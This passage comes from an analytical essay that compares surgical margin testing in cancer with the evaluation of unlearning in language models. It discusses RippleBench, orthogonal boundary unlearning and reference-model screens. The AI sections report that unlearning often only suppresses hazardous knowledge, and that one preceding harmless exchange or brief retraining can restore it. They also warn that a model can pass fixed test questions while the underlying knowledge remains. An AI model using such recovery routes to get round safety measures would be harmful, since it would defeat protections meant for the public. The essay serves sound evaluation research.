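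### Testing for tumour DNA

A laboratory can search a margin for the tumour's DNA as well as for cells that look abnormal. In *Molecular Assessment of Histopathological Staging in Squamous-Cell Carcinoma*, Brennan, Mao and colleagues (1995) tried this in 25 patients with head and neck cancer whose margins had looked clear under the microscope. Each tumour had a mutation in p53, a gene that normally restrains the growth of damaged cells. The researchers searched each patient's margins for the mutation found in that patient's tumour.

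In 13 of the 25 patients, the clear margins contained cells related to the tumour. The cancer later returned locally in 5 of those 13 and in none of the other 12, which suggests that these cells made recurrence more likely.

With only 25 patients, though, the result is fragile. Even if the true recurrence rate were 20 percent, seeing none among 12 patients would be unsurprising. And most patients with mutated cells at the margin had not had a recurrence, perhaps because later treatment or the body's defences had stopped the cells, or because the cells had not yet had time to grow.

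A later, larger study had less encouraging results. Poeta, Manola and colleagues (2009), in *The Ligamp TP53 assay for detection of minimal residual disease*, used LigAmp, which measures the amount of mutant DNA in a margin, on samples from 95 patients. Cancer returned locally in 15 patients, and the test had been positive in 9 of them and negative in 6. It was also positive in 26 patients who had no local recurrence.

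That works out to recurrence in 9 of 35 patients (26 percent) after a positive result and 6 of 60 (10 percent) after a clean one. A patient's risk before the test was about 16 percent, so a clean result was mildly reassuring, much like the clear bread-loaf results in the previous section. These figures probably overstate the test's accuracy, because Poeta and colleagues chose the cut-off that best picked out the recurrences in these same patients. A cut-off chosen in advance would usually do worse. Overall, the test was only slightly better than light microscopy, and the difference could have been due to chance.

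Despite its sensitivity, the test missed 6 of 15 recurrences. Poeta and colleagues may have sampled the wrong part of the margin, or the recurrences may have come from tumour that never reached the margin. A more sensitive test would help with neither problem, but it would help if the sample contained tumour cells too few or too normal-looking for a pathologist to recognise.

Blood tests avoid the problem of where to sample. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the bloodstream. After surgery, a laboratory can test for these fragments, often by looking for mutations it has already identified in the patient's tumour. The fragments may come from the edge of the wound, a separate growth or another organ.

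*Postoperative ctDNA could potentially spare patients from unnecessary adjuvant therapy* (Asad, Flores Pusarico and colleagues, 2026) combined eight studies of head and neck cancer, with 325 patients in all. The risk of recurrence or death at any given time was about ten times as high in patients with detectable tumour DNA after treatment as in those without it (95 percent confidence interval 5.6 to 18). This association is much stronger than studies of margins usually report, although the two kinds of study measure different outcomes over different periods.

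Some patients with clean blood tests after surgery still had recurrences. In one of the eight studies, with 24 patients, 20 percent of those with a clean result soon after surgery later had a recurrence or died. In another, 12.6 percent of those with a clean result had a recurrence within a year. The strongest results came from a study of 76 patients, in which tests on blood taken at least two weeks after surgery detected 91 percent of recurrences. The studies used different tests at different times, some sampling patients repeatedly for months, and Asad and colleagues still consider the method investigational. A small tumour deposit may also shed too little DNA to detect.

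### What margins predict

Margins are still informative. Moran and colleagues based their guideline on a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 28,162 breast cancer patients, all treated with lumpectomy and radiotherapy and followed for a median of 6.6 years. In the 19 studies that reported margins in enough detail, the odds of recurrence in the same breast were 2.44 times as high after a positive margin as after a clear one (95 percent confidence interval 1.97 to 3.03). Adjusting for hormone treatment or an extra dose of radiation hardly changed this ratio.

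If 5 percent of women with clear margins have a recurrence, an odds ratio of 2.44 implies that about 11 percent of women with positive margins would have one. That difference is large enough to justify another operation for many patients, but nearly nine in ten women with positive margins would have no recurrence over the same period.

Other cancers show a similar pattern. Rubert, Bagan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of surgical margins on recurrence and survival rate*, reviewed 16 studies of mouth cancer covering 20,812 patients and found that the odds of local recurrence were 2.72 times as high when the margin was positive. They also cite a recurrence risk of about 20 percent even when the margin is clear by 5 mm or more. Nearly all this evidence is observational, so a positive margin may partly be a sign of a larger or more aggressive tumour, which would be more likely to return however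 the surgeon removed it.

The breast cancer meta-analysis found no clear sign that wider clear margins prevent more recurrences, though they ought to prevent many if most recurrences came from tumour just beyond the cut. Compared with a required margin of 1 mm, the odds ratio for recurrence was 0.91 for 2 mm and 0.77 for 5 mm, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Moran and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be growths centimetres away, like those Holland and colleagues found, which a few more millimetres of margin would not reach.

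Patients who need more surgery to get a clear margin do not always do as well as patients whose margin was clear the first time. Devaraja and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies of mouth cancer in which further cutting after a positive margin did not significantly improve local control. They point out that surgeons have trouble finding the site of the positive margin again in the wound. A tumour that reached the margin may also be the kind that spreads in ways the surgeon can't see.

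A developer who repeats unlearning until a model passes a fixed set of test questions could have the same problem. The last round might remove only what those questions detect, and the earlier failures would still be a reason for concern.

Margins work best when a tumour grows as one connected mass and the laboratory examines nearly all of the cut surface. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, often grows this way, and Mohs surgery includes that near-complete examination. *Surgical excision versus Mohs' micrographic surgery for basal cell carcinoma* (van Loo, Mosterd and colleagues, 2014) reports a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 612 facial tumours to Mohs surgery or ordinary excision and followed the patients for ten years.

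| Tumours | Recurrence after Mohs surgery | Recurrence after ordinary excision | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 treated for the first time | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.100 |
| 204 that had returned after earlier treatment | 3.9% | 13.5% | 0.023 |

The difference was statistically significant only for tumours that had already returned once, but the other difference was in the same direction and of similar size. This is unusually direct evidence that examining more of the margin, and cutting again where tumour appears, prevents recurrences. About 4 percent of tumours still came back after Mohs surgery, a rough indication of how much error remains under nearly ideal conditions.

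The advantage may not extend to other skin cancers. AMJ's *Mohs Surgery Preserves More Tissue in Common Skin Cancer* describes a 2026 Dutch study of 903 squamous cell carcinomas, in which 3.3 percent returned within five years after Mohs surgery and 1.7 percent after ordinary excision. Doctors had chosen Mohs surgery for the riskier tumours, and after adjustment for tumour stage the difference could easily have been due to chance. There were too few recurrences to show whether either operation was better.

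### What "no ink on tumour" means

Moran and colleagues recommended that surgeons treating invasive breast cancer with lumpectomy and whole-breast radiotherapy accept a margin as clear if no tumour touches the ink. Before this, about one in four women who had a lumpectomy had another operation, and nearly half of those operations were to widen a margin that was already clear by this standard. According to the American Society of Breast Surgeons' *Breast Cancer Breast Conservation Surgery Margins* (2024), a later meta-analysis found that the share of women having a second operation fell from 22 to 14 percent after the guidelines came out.

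The panel accepted this rule but stated explicitly that a clear margin does not guarantee that no tumour remains. Morrow, who co-chaired the panel, and Pilewskie think a clear margin means so little tumour remains that radiotherapy will probably control it. Multiple tumours in one breast are also no longer an automatic reason to remove the whole breast. *Association Between the Number of Invasive Tumor Foci and Axillary Nodal Burden* cites a trial in which women with two or three tumours had lumpectomy and radiotherapy, and only 3.1 percent had a local recurrence within five years.

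Researchers still disagree about whether tumour touching the ink is the right dividing line. The meta-analysis had too few studies to compare it directly with a 1 mm rule, so the panel relied partly on the low recurrence rates in B-06 and on improvements in drug treatment. Michael and colleagues argue for a margin of at least 1 mm. In their Manchester patients, margins under 1 mm were associated with more local recurrence even after they excluded patients with tumour at the ink. The remaining patients' margins would all have counted as clear under the American guideline. Their study was observational, as was most of the evidence behind the guideline.

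According to Pilewskie and Morrow, what a clear margin means depends on the treatment that follows surgery. In B-06, women whose cancer had reached their lymph nodes also received chemotherapy, while women with unaffected nodes did not. Among women who had radiotherapy, 5 percent of those given chemotherapy had a recurrence in the breast within 12 years, compared with 12 percent of those not given it. More recently, the three-year local recurrence rate after breast-conserving treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer fell from 7 percent to 1 percent after hospitals adopted the drug trastuzumab.

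This is a serious difficulty for the comparison with unlearning. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model get no equivalent of radiotherapy, so an amount of residue that would be harmless in a patient might be dangerous in a model.

Doctors also needed decades of follow-up to learn how well a clear margin predicts that cancer will not return. Short studies can miss many recurrences. In van Loo and colleagues' trial, 56 percent of the recurrences among first-time tumours came more than five years after treatment. Results from one group of patients also may not apply to another. The 2014 guideline did not cover women who had chemotherapy before surgery, because chemotherapy can shrink a tumour unevenly and leave scattered pieces of it. By 2024 the American Society of Breast Surgeons had extended the "no ink" rule to these women, citing several large follow-up studies of such patients. In one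 of these studies, with 582 patients, cancer returned in the breast within four years in 2 percent of those with margins wider than 2 mm and 3 percent of those with narrower margins.

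## Where is the edge of an unlearned capability, and what do questions asked there find?

Unlearning changes a model's weights in place, so it leaves no specimen whose margin a tester could ink. A developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but nobody can reliably work out from the difference what the model has lost.

The closest equivalent to a surgical specimen is a comparison of the model's answers before and after unlearning. If the developer has kept the original model, a tester can ask both versions the same questions and note which ones only the original answers correctly. This shows what the model lost, but only on the questions asked. The tester also has to decide what counts as close to the unlearned material before there is any edge to sample, whereas a pathologist starts with a specimen that already has a surface.

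### Four candidate edges

Starting from a question that the model should no longer answer, a tester can move away from it in at least four directions.

| Edge | What the tester changes | Measure of distance | Who chooses the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring topics | The subject of the question | Similarity between texts on the two subjects | The tester, who picks the texts and the way of comparing them |
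| New wordings and formats | The form of the question, keeping the same answer | Usually none, only a list of kinds of change | The tester |
| Neighbouring activations | The prompt, guided by what the model computes for it | Angle or distance between activations at some layer | Training fixes the activations, and the tester picks the layer and the prompts |
| Neighbouring weights | The model itself | Number of training steps, or size of the change in the weights | Anyone who holds the weights |

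Neighbouring topics come closest to what people mean when they ask whether related knowledge is gone. But the tester has to use an outside measure of similarity to decide which topics are neighbours, and that measure may not match how the model organises the subject.

When a question is reworded or reformatted, its right answer stays the same, so a correct answer always counts against the unlearning. Small changes of format can matter a great deal. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the Enron emails, a public archive of about 500,000 messages from an American energy company. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to make it forget personal details such as email addresses. One method, DPO, trains a model to prefer a substitute answer such as "I don't know". Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 15 percent of plain questions, and 30 percent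 when a few solved examples came before the question. After DPO, it correctly answered none of the plain questions but still 31 percent of those with examples.

Two prompts are neighbours in activation space if the model computes similar numbers for them. This measure comes from the model itself, but a person may not be able to tell whether two prompts are close by reading them.

To test neighbouring weights, the tester keeps the same questions and changes the model, usually by training it a little further, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do.

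### How RippleBench measures distance from the target

Most tests of unlearning use questions about the forgotten subject and a general exam such as MMLU, with little in between. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) adds questions at graded distances from the forgotten subject.

Let θ be the original model and θ′ the altered one, and let *U*(θ, *c*) be the share of questions about a concept *c* that the original answers correctly. The loss on that concept is

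$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

The ripple effect at distance *x* from a target *t* is the average loss over all concepts that lie at that distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(c)\;\big|\;d(t,c)=x\big]$$

If unlearning works as intended, *R* is large close to the target and nearly zero far away. Rinberg and colleagues don't specify what shape the curve should have in between, because that depends on how much nearby knowledge a developer is willing to lose. They also leave the choice of distance *d* to whoever uses the framework.

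They built their biology benchmark in four stages.

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and names the topic it tests. A question about how anthrax toxin forms, for instance, yields the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. This stage produced 584 different starting topics.
2. A search system compares each starting topic with the articles in the English Wikipedia and ranks the 1,000 most similar. An article's place in this ranking is its distance from the topic.
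3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions based on them, with four options each.
4. The researchers put the questions to the original and altered models and calculate the loss at each distance.

The resulting benchmark has 352,961 different questions on about 70,000 topics. Many articles are neighbours of several starting topics, and the benchmark counts each article at its distance from each of those topics.

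The ten articles nearest to influenza B virus include some on other influenza viruses. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia appear between ranks 10 and 50, general virology between 100 and 250, and DNA sequencing and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond 500, the search returns unrelated articles, such as lists of films.

A neighbour's rank is only a rough measure of how closely it is related to a subject, because rank depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on that subject. Rinberg and colleagues note that the 400th neighbour of influenza may still be closely related to it, while the 50th neighbour of the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be unrelated. Shared names also distort the ranking. The nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, is a music album of the same name.

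Paid raters judged which of two topics was closer to a starting topic. When one was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, 85 to 97 percent of the judgments agreed with the measure's ranking. When both were distant, agreement was no better than chance. The measure can therefore separate near topics from distant ones, but locating an edge requires finer distinctions.

### What the questions found

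Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama3-8B-Instruct. With every method, accuracy fell most near the target and recovered with distance, though some loss remained beyond the 50th neighbour. GradDiff and TAR caused the largest losses, both near the target and far from it. GradDiff trains a model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set, and TAR also tries to make the change hard to undo. Near the target, both methods left accuracy more than 25 percent below the original model's. In general, the methods that removed more near the target removed more everywhere.

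When the researchers applied the unlearning method ELM to three other model families, the curves were nearly identical, which suggests that their shape depends on the method rather than the model. If so, certifiers could use results from earlier models to help predict how the same method will behave on a new one, much as doctors rely on the follow-up of earlier patients.

The most important result for edge testing is that the altered models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about immediately neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this gap "the bomb next door", but they show it only in graphs and give no number for it. The gap is much smaller when they measure distance by raw similarity rather than by rank, because ranking exaggerates small differences close to the target.

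An earlier version of *RippleBench*, with 49,247 questions, shows a similar gap even at distance zero, where the questions are new but the topics come from WMDP. It concludes that forgetting depended more on whether a topic was in WMDP than on how far away it was.

Rinberg and colleagues infer that unlearning is very localised and that current methods suppress particular examples more than the underlying concepts. If so, edge testing works well as a screen, because the surviving knowledge is right next to the forgotten examples and even a few questions there would reveal it.

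But the gap may also arise because the RippleBench questions are easier to guess. The correct option is C in 44.1 percent of them and B in another 37.6 percent. A model that always chose C would score 44 percent, compared with 25 percent on a test with evenly distributed answers. The human checks also suggest that the questions are easy to guess. On a subset of easier questions, people who had not seen the underlying facts chose the right answer 47.6 percent of the time and "I don't know" 26.8 percent of the time. Assuming that "I don't know" counted as wrong, they were right on about 65 percent of the questions they attempted.

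The researchers point out that the uneven answers do not distort the loss Δ, because both models answer the same questions. But the gap compares scores on two different sets of questions. They also argue that the human checks rule out a fault in the benchmark, since people did equally well at every distance. That result shows that distant RippleBench questions are no easier than near ones, but it does not show that RippleBench questions are as hard as the ones experts wrote for WMDP.

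A fairer comparison would allow for guessing. If *g* is the score of a model with no knowledge of the subject, then

$$\text{share of knowledge lost} = \frac{U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c)}{U(\theta,c)-g}$$

Suppose the original model scores 70 percent on neighbouring topics and the altered one scores 45 percent. The altered model has lost 56 percent of what it knew about those topics if *g* is 25 percent, but 96 percent if *g* is 44 percent. Without a reference model to show which value of *g* is right, it is hard to tell how much of that knowledge survives.

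### What a correct answer near the edge means

A correct answer near the edge of an unlearned capability may be one the developer wants, whereas a tumour cell at a surgical margin is always unwanted. For example, a model used in a hospital should know about viral pneumonia, even though the topic is closely related to influenza.

How much a correct answer reveals depends on how likely it would be in each case. Let *r* be the probability of a correct answer if hazardous knowledge has survived, and *k* the probability if that knowledge is gone but legitimate knowledge is intact. Then

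$$\text{odds of residue after a correct answer} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{k}$$

A pathologist who never mistakes normal cells for tumour has a *k* of zero, so a single sighting of tumour is conclusive. For a question about herd immunity, *r* and *k* might both be 0.9, and the answer would leave the odds unchanged. For a four-option question that only someone with hazardous knowledge could answer without guessing, *k* is 0.25, and a correct answer can multiply the odds by up to four.

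The most informative questions therefore lie just inside the edge, but they are also the most dangerous to write and publish. WMDP, the standard benchmark, avoids them for this reason, so it already tests something close to an edge. The similar scores on its public and withheld biology questions modestly support the idea that questions near the edge can show what lies further in. The support is limited because there are only 122 withheld questions, which makes a score near 30 percent uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and because both sets are multiple-choice questions from the same group of experts.

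A developer could try to make the edge easier to interpret by removing more knowledge than necessary, as a surgeon removes a rim of normal tissue around a tumor. RMU had this effect unintentionally when it reduced two models' accuracy on introductory virology to chance. Patients can usually do without the extra tissue, but losing introductory virology would make a model less useful to people who use it for biology.

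### A case where the edge looked almost perfect

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to remove hazardous abilities without affecting related harmless ones. The work relies on ConceptGuard, a collection of 2,595 pairs that each match a hazardous request with a harmless one from the same field, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking that a patch has fixed it.

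The main version of the method has four steps.

1. Run harmless requests through the original model and record the activations that enter one of the weight matrices, *W*, in each of the last quarter of the layers.
2. Find the smallest set of directions, *V*, that accounts for 95 percent of the activations' total squared length.
3. Construct a projection, *P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ, which deletes from any activation the part that lies along those directions.
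4. Train a small addition to the weights, Δ*W*, to make hazardous cybersecurity text less likely, but let it act only on what remains after the projection.

For an activation *h*, the altered layer computes

$$W'h = Wh + \Delta W\,P\,h$$

If *h* lies entirely along the harmless directions, then *Ph* is zero and that layer's output does not change. In this approach, the edge is the geometric boundary of the region that harmless activations occupy.

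The location of this edge still depends on the researcher's choices. In one set of measurements, the region took up 4 percent of the available dimensions with 10 harmless requests and 27 percent with 500. With 500 requests, raising the threshold from 95 to 99 percent expanded it to 59 percent. By contrast, the size of a tissue margin does not change with the number of sections a laboratory cuts. Ronchetti also cautions that "boundary" refers to how the prompts were paired, not to a measured distance in activation space.

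The table shows how one model, Qwen3.5-4B, performed on 519 pairs of requests held out from training and on two multiple-choice exams.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests the model complied with | 519 of 519 | 519 of 519 |
| Hazardous requests it complied with | 93 of 519 (17.92%) | 8 of 519 (1.54%) |
| The same hazardous requests, each after one harmless question and answer | 194 of 519 (37.38%) | 82 of 519 (15.80%) |
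| WMDP cybersecurity questions answered correctly | 49.32% | 48.01% |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 73.86% | 72.92% |

Compliance with plain hazardous requests fell by 91.4 percent, and the model still complied with every harmless one. Another comparison in the same paper gives a fall from 22.5 to 3.9 percent. A tester who used these requests to sample both sides of the edge would have seen an almost perfect separation. Yet the model answered only about 26 fewer of the 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly. Putting one harmless example before the request also raised the number of hazardous requests it complied with from 8 to 82.

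Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the hazardous facts. Results from other models support this. SmolLM3-3B complied with nearly every hazardous request both before and after the method was applied, presumably because it had no habit of refusing for the method to strengthen. On Granite-4.2-3B, WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell from 38.4 to 28.1 percent, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3 percent.

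The multiple-choice scores show that a model can behave well on both sides of an edge despite having lost very little knowledge. They do not prove that Qwen could still help an attacker, because recognising a right answer is easier than writing out a working method. In this case, the type of task affected the results more than how close the questions were to the edge.

### Does surviving knowledge have to touch the edge?

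Tumours grow by cell division, so the tissue a surgeon misses is often connected to the tissue removed, although some cancers grow in separate places. A model learns from millions of documents, so its pieces of hazardous knowledge need not be connected in this way. Experiments are needed to show whether surviving knowledge lies close to forgotten knowledge, and two 2026 studies of private information seem at first to disagree.

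In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a forget set does not match what a model knows. They used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, to control what the model learned. For each of 20 authors, they taught the model ten facts and put only five in the forget set. They then unlearned those five by gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the listed answers less likely. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the correct answers.

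| Facts | Before unlearning | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| About the same authors, but not in the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

Knowledge of the unlisted facts declined about as much as knowledge of facts about other authors, so the loss was part of a general deterioration, and forgetting did not spread from one fact about a person to another.

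A test based on neighbouring topics could have found the surviving facts, because they concerned the same people as the forgotten ones. But the tester would have to know which facts to ask about, and someone who already had the full list could have put those facts in the forget set.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Enron emails. They gave each unlearning method a list of only 20 percent of the private records and tested the rest separately. One method, NPO, trains the model away from the listed answers more gradually than gradient ascent does. Before unlearning, the model revealed 14.5 percent of the records overall in reply to plain questions. After NPO, it revealed 0.49 percent of the listed records and 0.49 percent of the unlisted ones. After brief retraining on 50 records, it revealed 57 percent of the listed records and 58 percent of the unlisted ones, while a reference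 model given the same retraining revealed 13 percent.

In this experiment, results on the listed records predicted results on the unlisted ones very well, as a margin test requires. But plain questions were a poor way to tell whether the information was gone from either group.

The form of the questions may explain the disagreement. All of the Enron questions follow one template, asking for a type of personal detail about a named person, so the model may have become worse at answering such questions about anyone. The TOFU facts that Kim and colleagues used were probably more varied. Forgetting may also spread between hazardous subjects. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports that models lost harmful knowledge that was not in the unlearning data.

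Both studies offer a way to predict where forgetting will spread. For any question, a researcher can calculate a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error on the answer. Suppose one step of gradient ascent on a forget set *F* changes the weights by η times its gradient, *g*<sub>F</sub>, where η is the step size. The error on some other set of questions *D* then changes by approximately

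$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\; g_F \cdot g_D$$

If the two gradients point the same way, unlearning *F* also damages *D*. If they are at right angles, a small step leaves *D* almost unaffected, however similar the subjects look to a person.

Chen and colleagues compared this measure with two others by testing how well each one's ranking of the unlisted Enron records matched how much the model forgot them. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean the measure was no help. For unlearning by gradient ascent, the correlation was 0.73 for similarity between gradients, at most 0.36 for similarity between activations, and −0.05 for a measure based on who had emailed whom.

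Gradient similarity therefore accounted for about half of the variation in forgetting, while the connections a human investigator would notice accounted for almost none. This undermines the usual reason for sampling an edge. If hazardous knowledge behaved the same way, the items most likely to survive would be those whose gradients were least like the forget set's. The tester should then look far from the forgotten material by this measure, whereas a surgeon looks for leftover tumour close to the cut.

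A tester can calculate a gradient only for a question and answer already in hand, so gradients are only a partial solution. The result may also hold only for personal details. Chen and colleagues argue that general knowledge has logical connections that a list of email addresses lacks, so forgetting in biology may follow meaning more closely.

### Mapping what the model knows before unlearning

Much of the trouble in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from not knowing in advance what the model had learned. Listing too much in the forget set also did harm. When the set included facts the model had never learned, the average probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 when it contained only learned facts. The model had no knowledge of the added facts to forget, so the training damaged other knowledge instead.

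Their remedy, CONFS, is to question the model before unlearning. They ask it about a person, break the replies into single facts, and use some of those facts to ask for further details. They then ask about each fact several times and discard those that get inconsistent answers. The remaining facts form the forget set.

This is perhaps the closest unlearning comes to marking a specimen before sectioning it, but the marking is not very accurate. In a larger TOFU experiment, 54 percent of the facts CONFS listed were not among those the researchers had taught the model. The figure was 91 percent for a simpler approach that asked a model to recall whatever it could. Unlearning did more damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep when the share of these untaught facts was higher.

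Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method deals with facts about named people and things, and that procedural knowledge may need a different approach. Hazardous capabilities involve a lot of procedural knowledge. Any map based on a model's own answers will also omit knowledge that doesn't appear in those answers.

### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues raise the problem that a model may recombine harmless knowledge into a hazardous capability, so removing every hazardous fact might not be enough. Suppose a hazardous procedure depends on two techniques that universities teach to undergraduates. The retain set protects both, and the model answers questions about either one correctly. Every test near the edge gives the desired result, but a capable model may still work out how to combine the techniques.

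The closest medical parallel is field cancerisation, in which normal-looking tissue later gives rise to a new tumour. Surgeons can sometimes remove more of that tissue, and a developer could likewise remove one of the techniques. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that harmless abilities may depend on the same technique.

The Alignment Forum page *distillation robustifies unlearning* contains a partial reply. To filter training data, a developer must predict which texts will lead to a dangerous capability. With unlearning, the developer can instead target harmful behaviour they have already seen, and keep refining the unlearning until that behaviour stops. This helps only with combinations that testers think to try and manage to bring out.

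The problem is probably worse in models that reason better. A weak model might know both techniques and never connect them, while a stronger one, or a weak one guided by an expert, might connect them easily. RippleBench would not detect this ability, because each of its questions draws on facts from a single article. A tester would have to set whole tasks, such as planning a procedure from beginning to end, and those tasks belong at the centre of the target, not at its edge.

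## Can a model's answers distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge?

An unlearned model may fail a test question because it has lost the knowledge, or because it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer. The tester sees the same failure in both cases.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds attenuation as a third possibility between suppression and removal. In attenuation, the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker, but someone may still recover part of it. The survey classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression. It counts a result as true forgetting only when the model behaves like a reference model, and only true forgetting protects against someone who has the weights.

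### Why a wrong answer proves little

Models can hold facts they do not state, even when nobody has tried to make them unlearn anything. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a proposed answer is correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one the model had given. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so someone asking questions could not necessarily have elicited these facts. Still, 1,000 wrong answers did not prove that the model lacked the fact.

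Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical reason why outputs can hide what a model holds. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of activations *h* by a matrix *W* and adds a constant list *b*, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that moving *h* along some direction *v* adds the same amount λ to every score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so for any number *a*,

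$$\text{softmax}\big(W(h+a v)+b\big)=\text{softmax}\big(Wh+b+a\lambda\mathbf{1}\big)=\text{softmax}\big(Wh+b\big)$$

The value of *a* could carry information about a forgotten fact without changing the probability of any next word. Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove a version of this result for directions that affect the scores only slightly. The proof shows that a model can retain knowledge internally while its outputs are suppressed. Experiments are needed to determine how often real unlearning methods leave a model in that state.

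### Models whose knowledge the testers controlled

Such an experiment needs models for which the researchers already know the right verdict, as they did for the Mohs specimens used to check bread-loafing. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) made some by teaching small open models invented facts that could not have been in the models' earlier training.

1. They took a base model and continued its training on four facts to forget and four to keep, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text.
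2. They started again from the same base model and repeated the training without the four facts to forget. This produced a reference model.
3. They applied several unlearning methods, at various settings, to the model from step 1. Each resulting model was a candidate.

The facts to keep are there to make the task realistic. Without them, a developer could unlearn perfectly by going back to the base model.

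Yang and Yeung ran the procedure on nine models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds for each model. That gave 45 combinations of model and seed, and 820 candidates.

Researchers with a reference model often judge a candidate by how closely its probabilities match the reference's on the wordings used in training. To check this criterion, Yang and Yeung asked about the same facts in wordings that neither the training nor the unlearning had used. They measured knowledge by the model's loss on the right answer. If the model gives that answer a probability *p*, the loss is

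$$L=-\ln p$$

This loss is measured in nats. A drop of one nat means the model gives the right answer about 2.7 times as much probability.

Candidates that matched the reference well on the trained wordings still retained the facts when the questions were reworded. Their loss was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), so they gave the right answers about 17 times the probability expected for such facts.

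Even a 17-fold increase in probability can leave the right answer improbable. Suppose the loss on an unknown fact is 6.6 nats, roughly the base model's loss on the facts to keep before it learned them. The right answer then has a probability of 0.14 percent, and a fall of 2.82 nats raises it to 2.3 percent. Such a model would still usually answer wrongly, so a tester who only counted right answers could easily miss the knowledge it still held.

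The results differed greatly by unlearning method. Some methods train the model against particular wordings, and 77 to 87 percent of their candidates showed signs of retaining the facts in other wordings. Methods that edit the weights more directly produced more consistent forgetting across wordings, but did more damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep.

A reference model is the best available standard for real absence of knowledge, but these candidates looked close to it because of the questions they were asked. A tester who reuses the forget set's wordings is therefore checking where suppression is most likely to have worked.

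### A screen that uses facts the model never learned

Developers of large models rarely have a reference model, so Yang and Yeung designed a screen that doesn't need one. It compares the forgotten facts with invented facts of the same kind that no model in the experiment learned.

1. Write new wordings for the forgotten facts and for the never-learned facts.
2. Measure the candidate's loss on each fact.
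3. Subtract the base model's loss on the same fact. For a fact *x*, this gives the change

$$\Delta(x)=L_{\text{candidate}}(x)-L_{\text{base}}(x)$$

4. Rank all the changes together. If those for the forgotten facts are significantly lower than those for the never-learned facts, reject the candidate.

The never-learned facts control for general damage. Suppose the base model's loss is 9 nats on every fact, and a candidate's is 9 on the forgotten facts and 12 on the never-learned ones. Unlearning has raised the candidate's loss by 3 nats on facts it never learned, so it probably still knows something about the forgotten facts that offsets the damage. The screen would reject it because its loss changed by 0 nats on one set and 3 on the other. If the forgotten facts were the only ones compared with the base model, the candidate would seem to have forgotten them perfectly.

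Yang and Yeung then tested the screen on models whose status they knew, using wordings reserved for this test. In all 45 cases, the screen rejected the model that had learned the facts and undergone no unlearning. It accepted the reference in 44 of 45. In an earlier check with other wordings, it had accepted the reference in 43.

These rates are much better than those of bread-loafing, but the untouched model is the easiest case to catch because it holds all four facts. Similarly, a test's success in finding a whole tumour tells a surgeon little about its ability to find scattered cells. Yang and Yeung also tested blends of the untouched model and the reference, and more of them passed the screen as the share of the reference rose. The screen should behave this way, but the result doesn't give its sensitivity for small residues.

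Of the 820 candidates, 322 passed the screen. Only 28 percent of those were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, meaning that the data were sufficient to show a difference of less than 0.93 nats. Yang and Yeung chose this tolerance by retraining reference models from scratch several times. None of these models had seen the facts, yet they typically differed from one another by up to 0.93 nats on a single fact.

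The other 72 percent did not all retain knowledge. Four facts per candidate were often too few to establish equivalence, and some candidates had overshot, making the right answer less likely than it would be for a model that had never encountered the fact. The screen rejects only losses that are too low, so these candidates pass. Overshooting is also suspicious, since not knowing a fact would not make the right answer especially unlikely.

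Yang and Yeung tried to get closer to a certificate by adding limits on the damage to facts the model was meant to keep and on how a candidate responded to retraining. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met their initial fixed limits. The reference model met them in only 1 of the 45 combinations, so the limits were poorly chosen. When Yang and Yeung reset the limits around the reference model's results, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations.

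Of those 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the widest tolerance, 2.92 nats, because its results varied most across repeated retraining. That tolerance is larger than the 2.82 nats that had originally revealed surviving knowledge. When the narrowest family tolerance, 0.82 nats, was applied to every model, only four candidates passed. A developer without a reference model could not set these limits.

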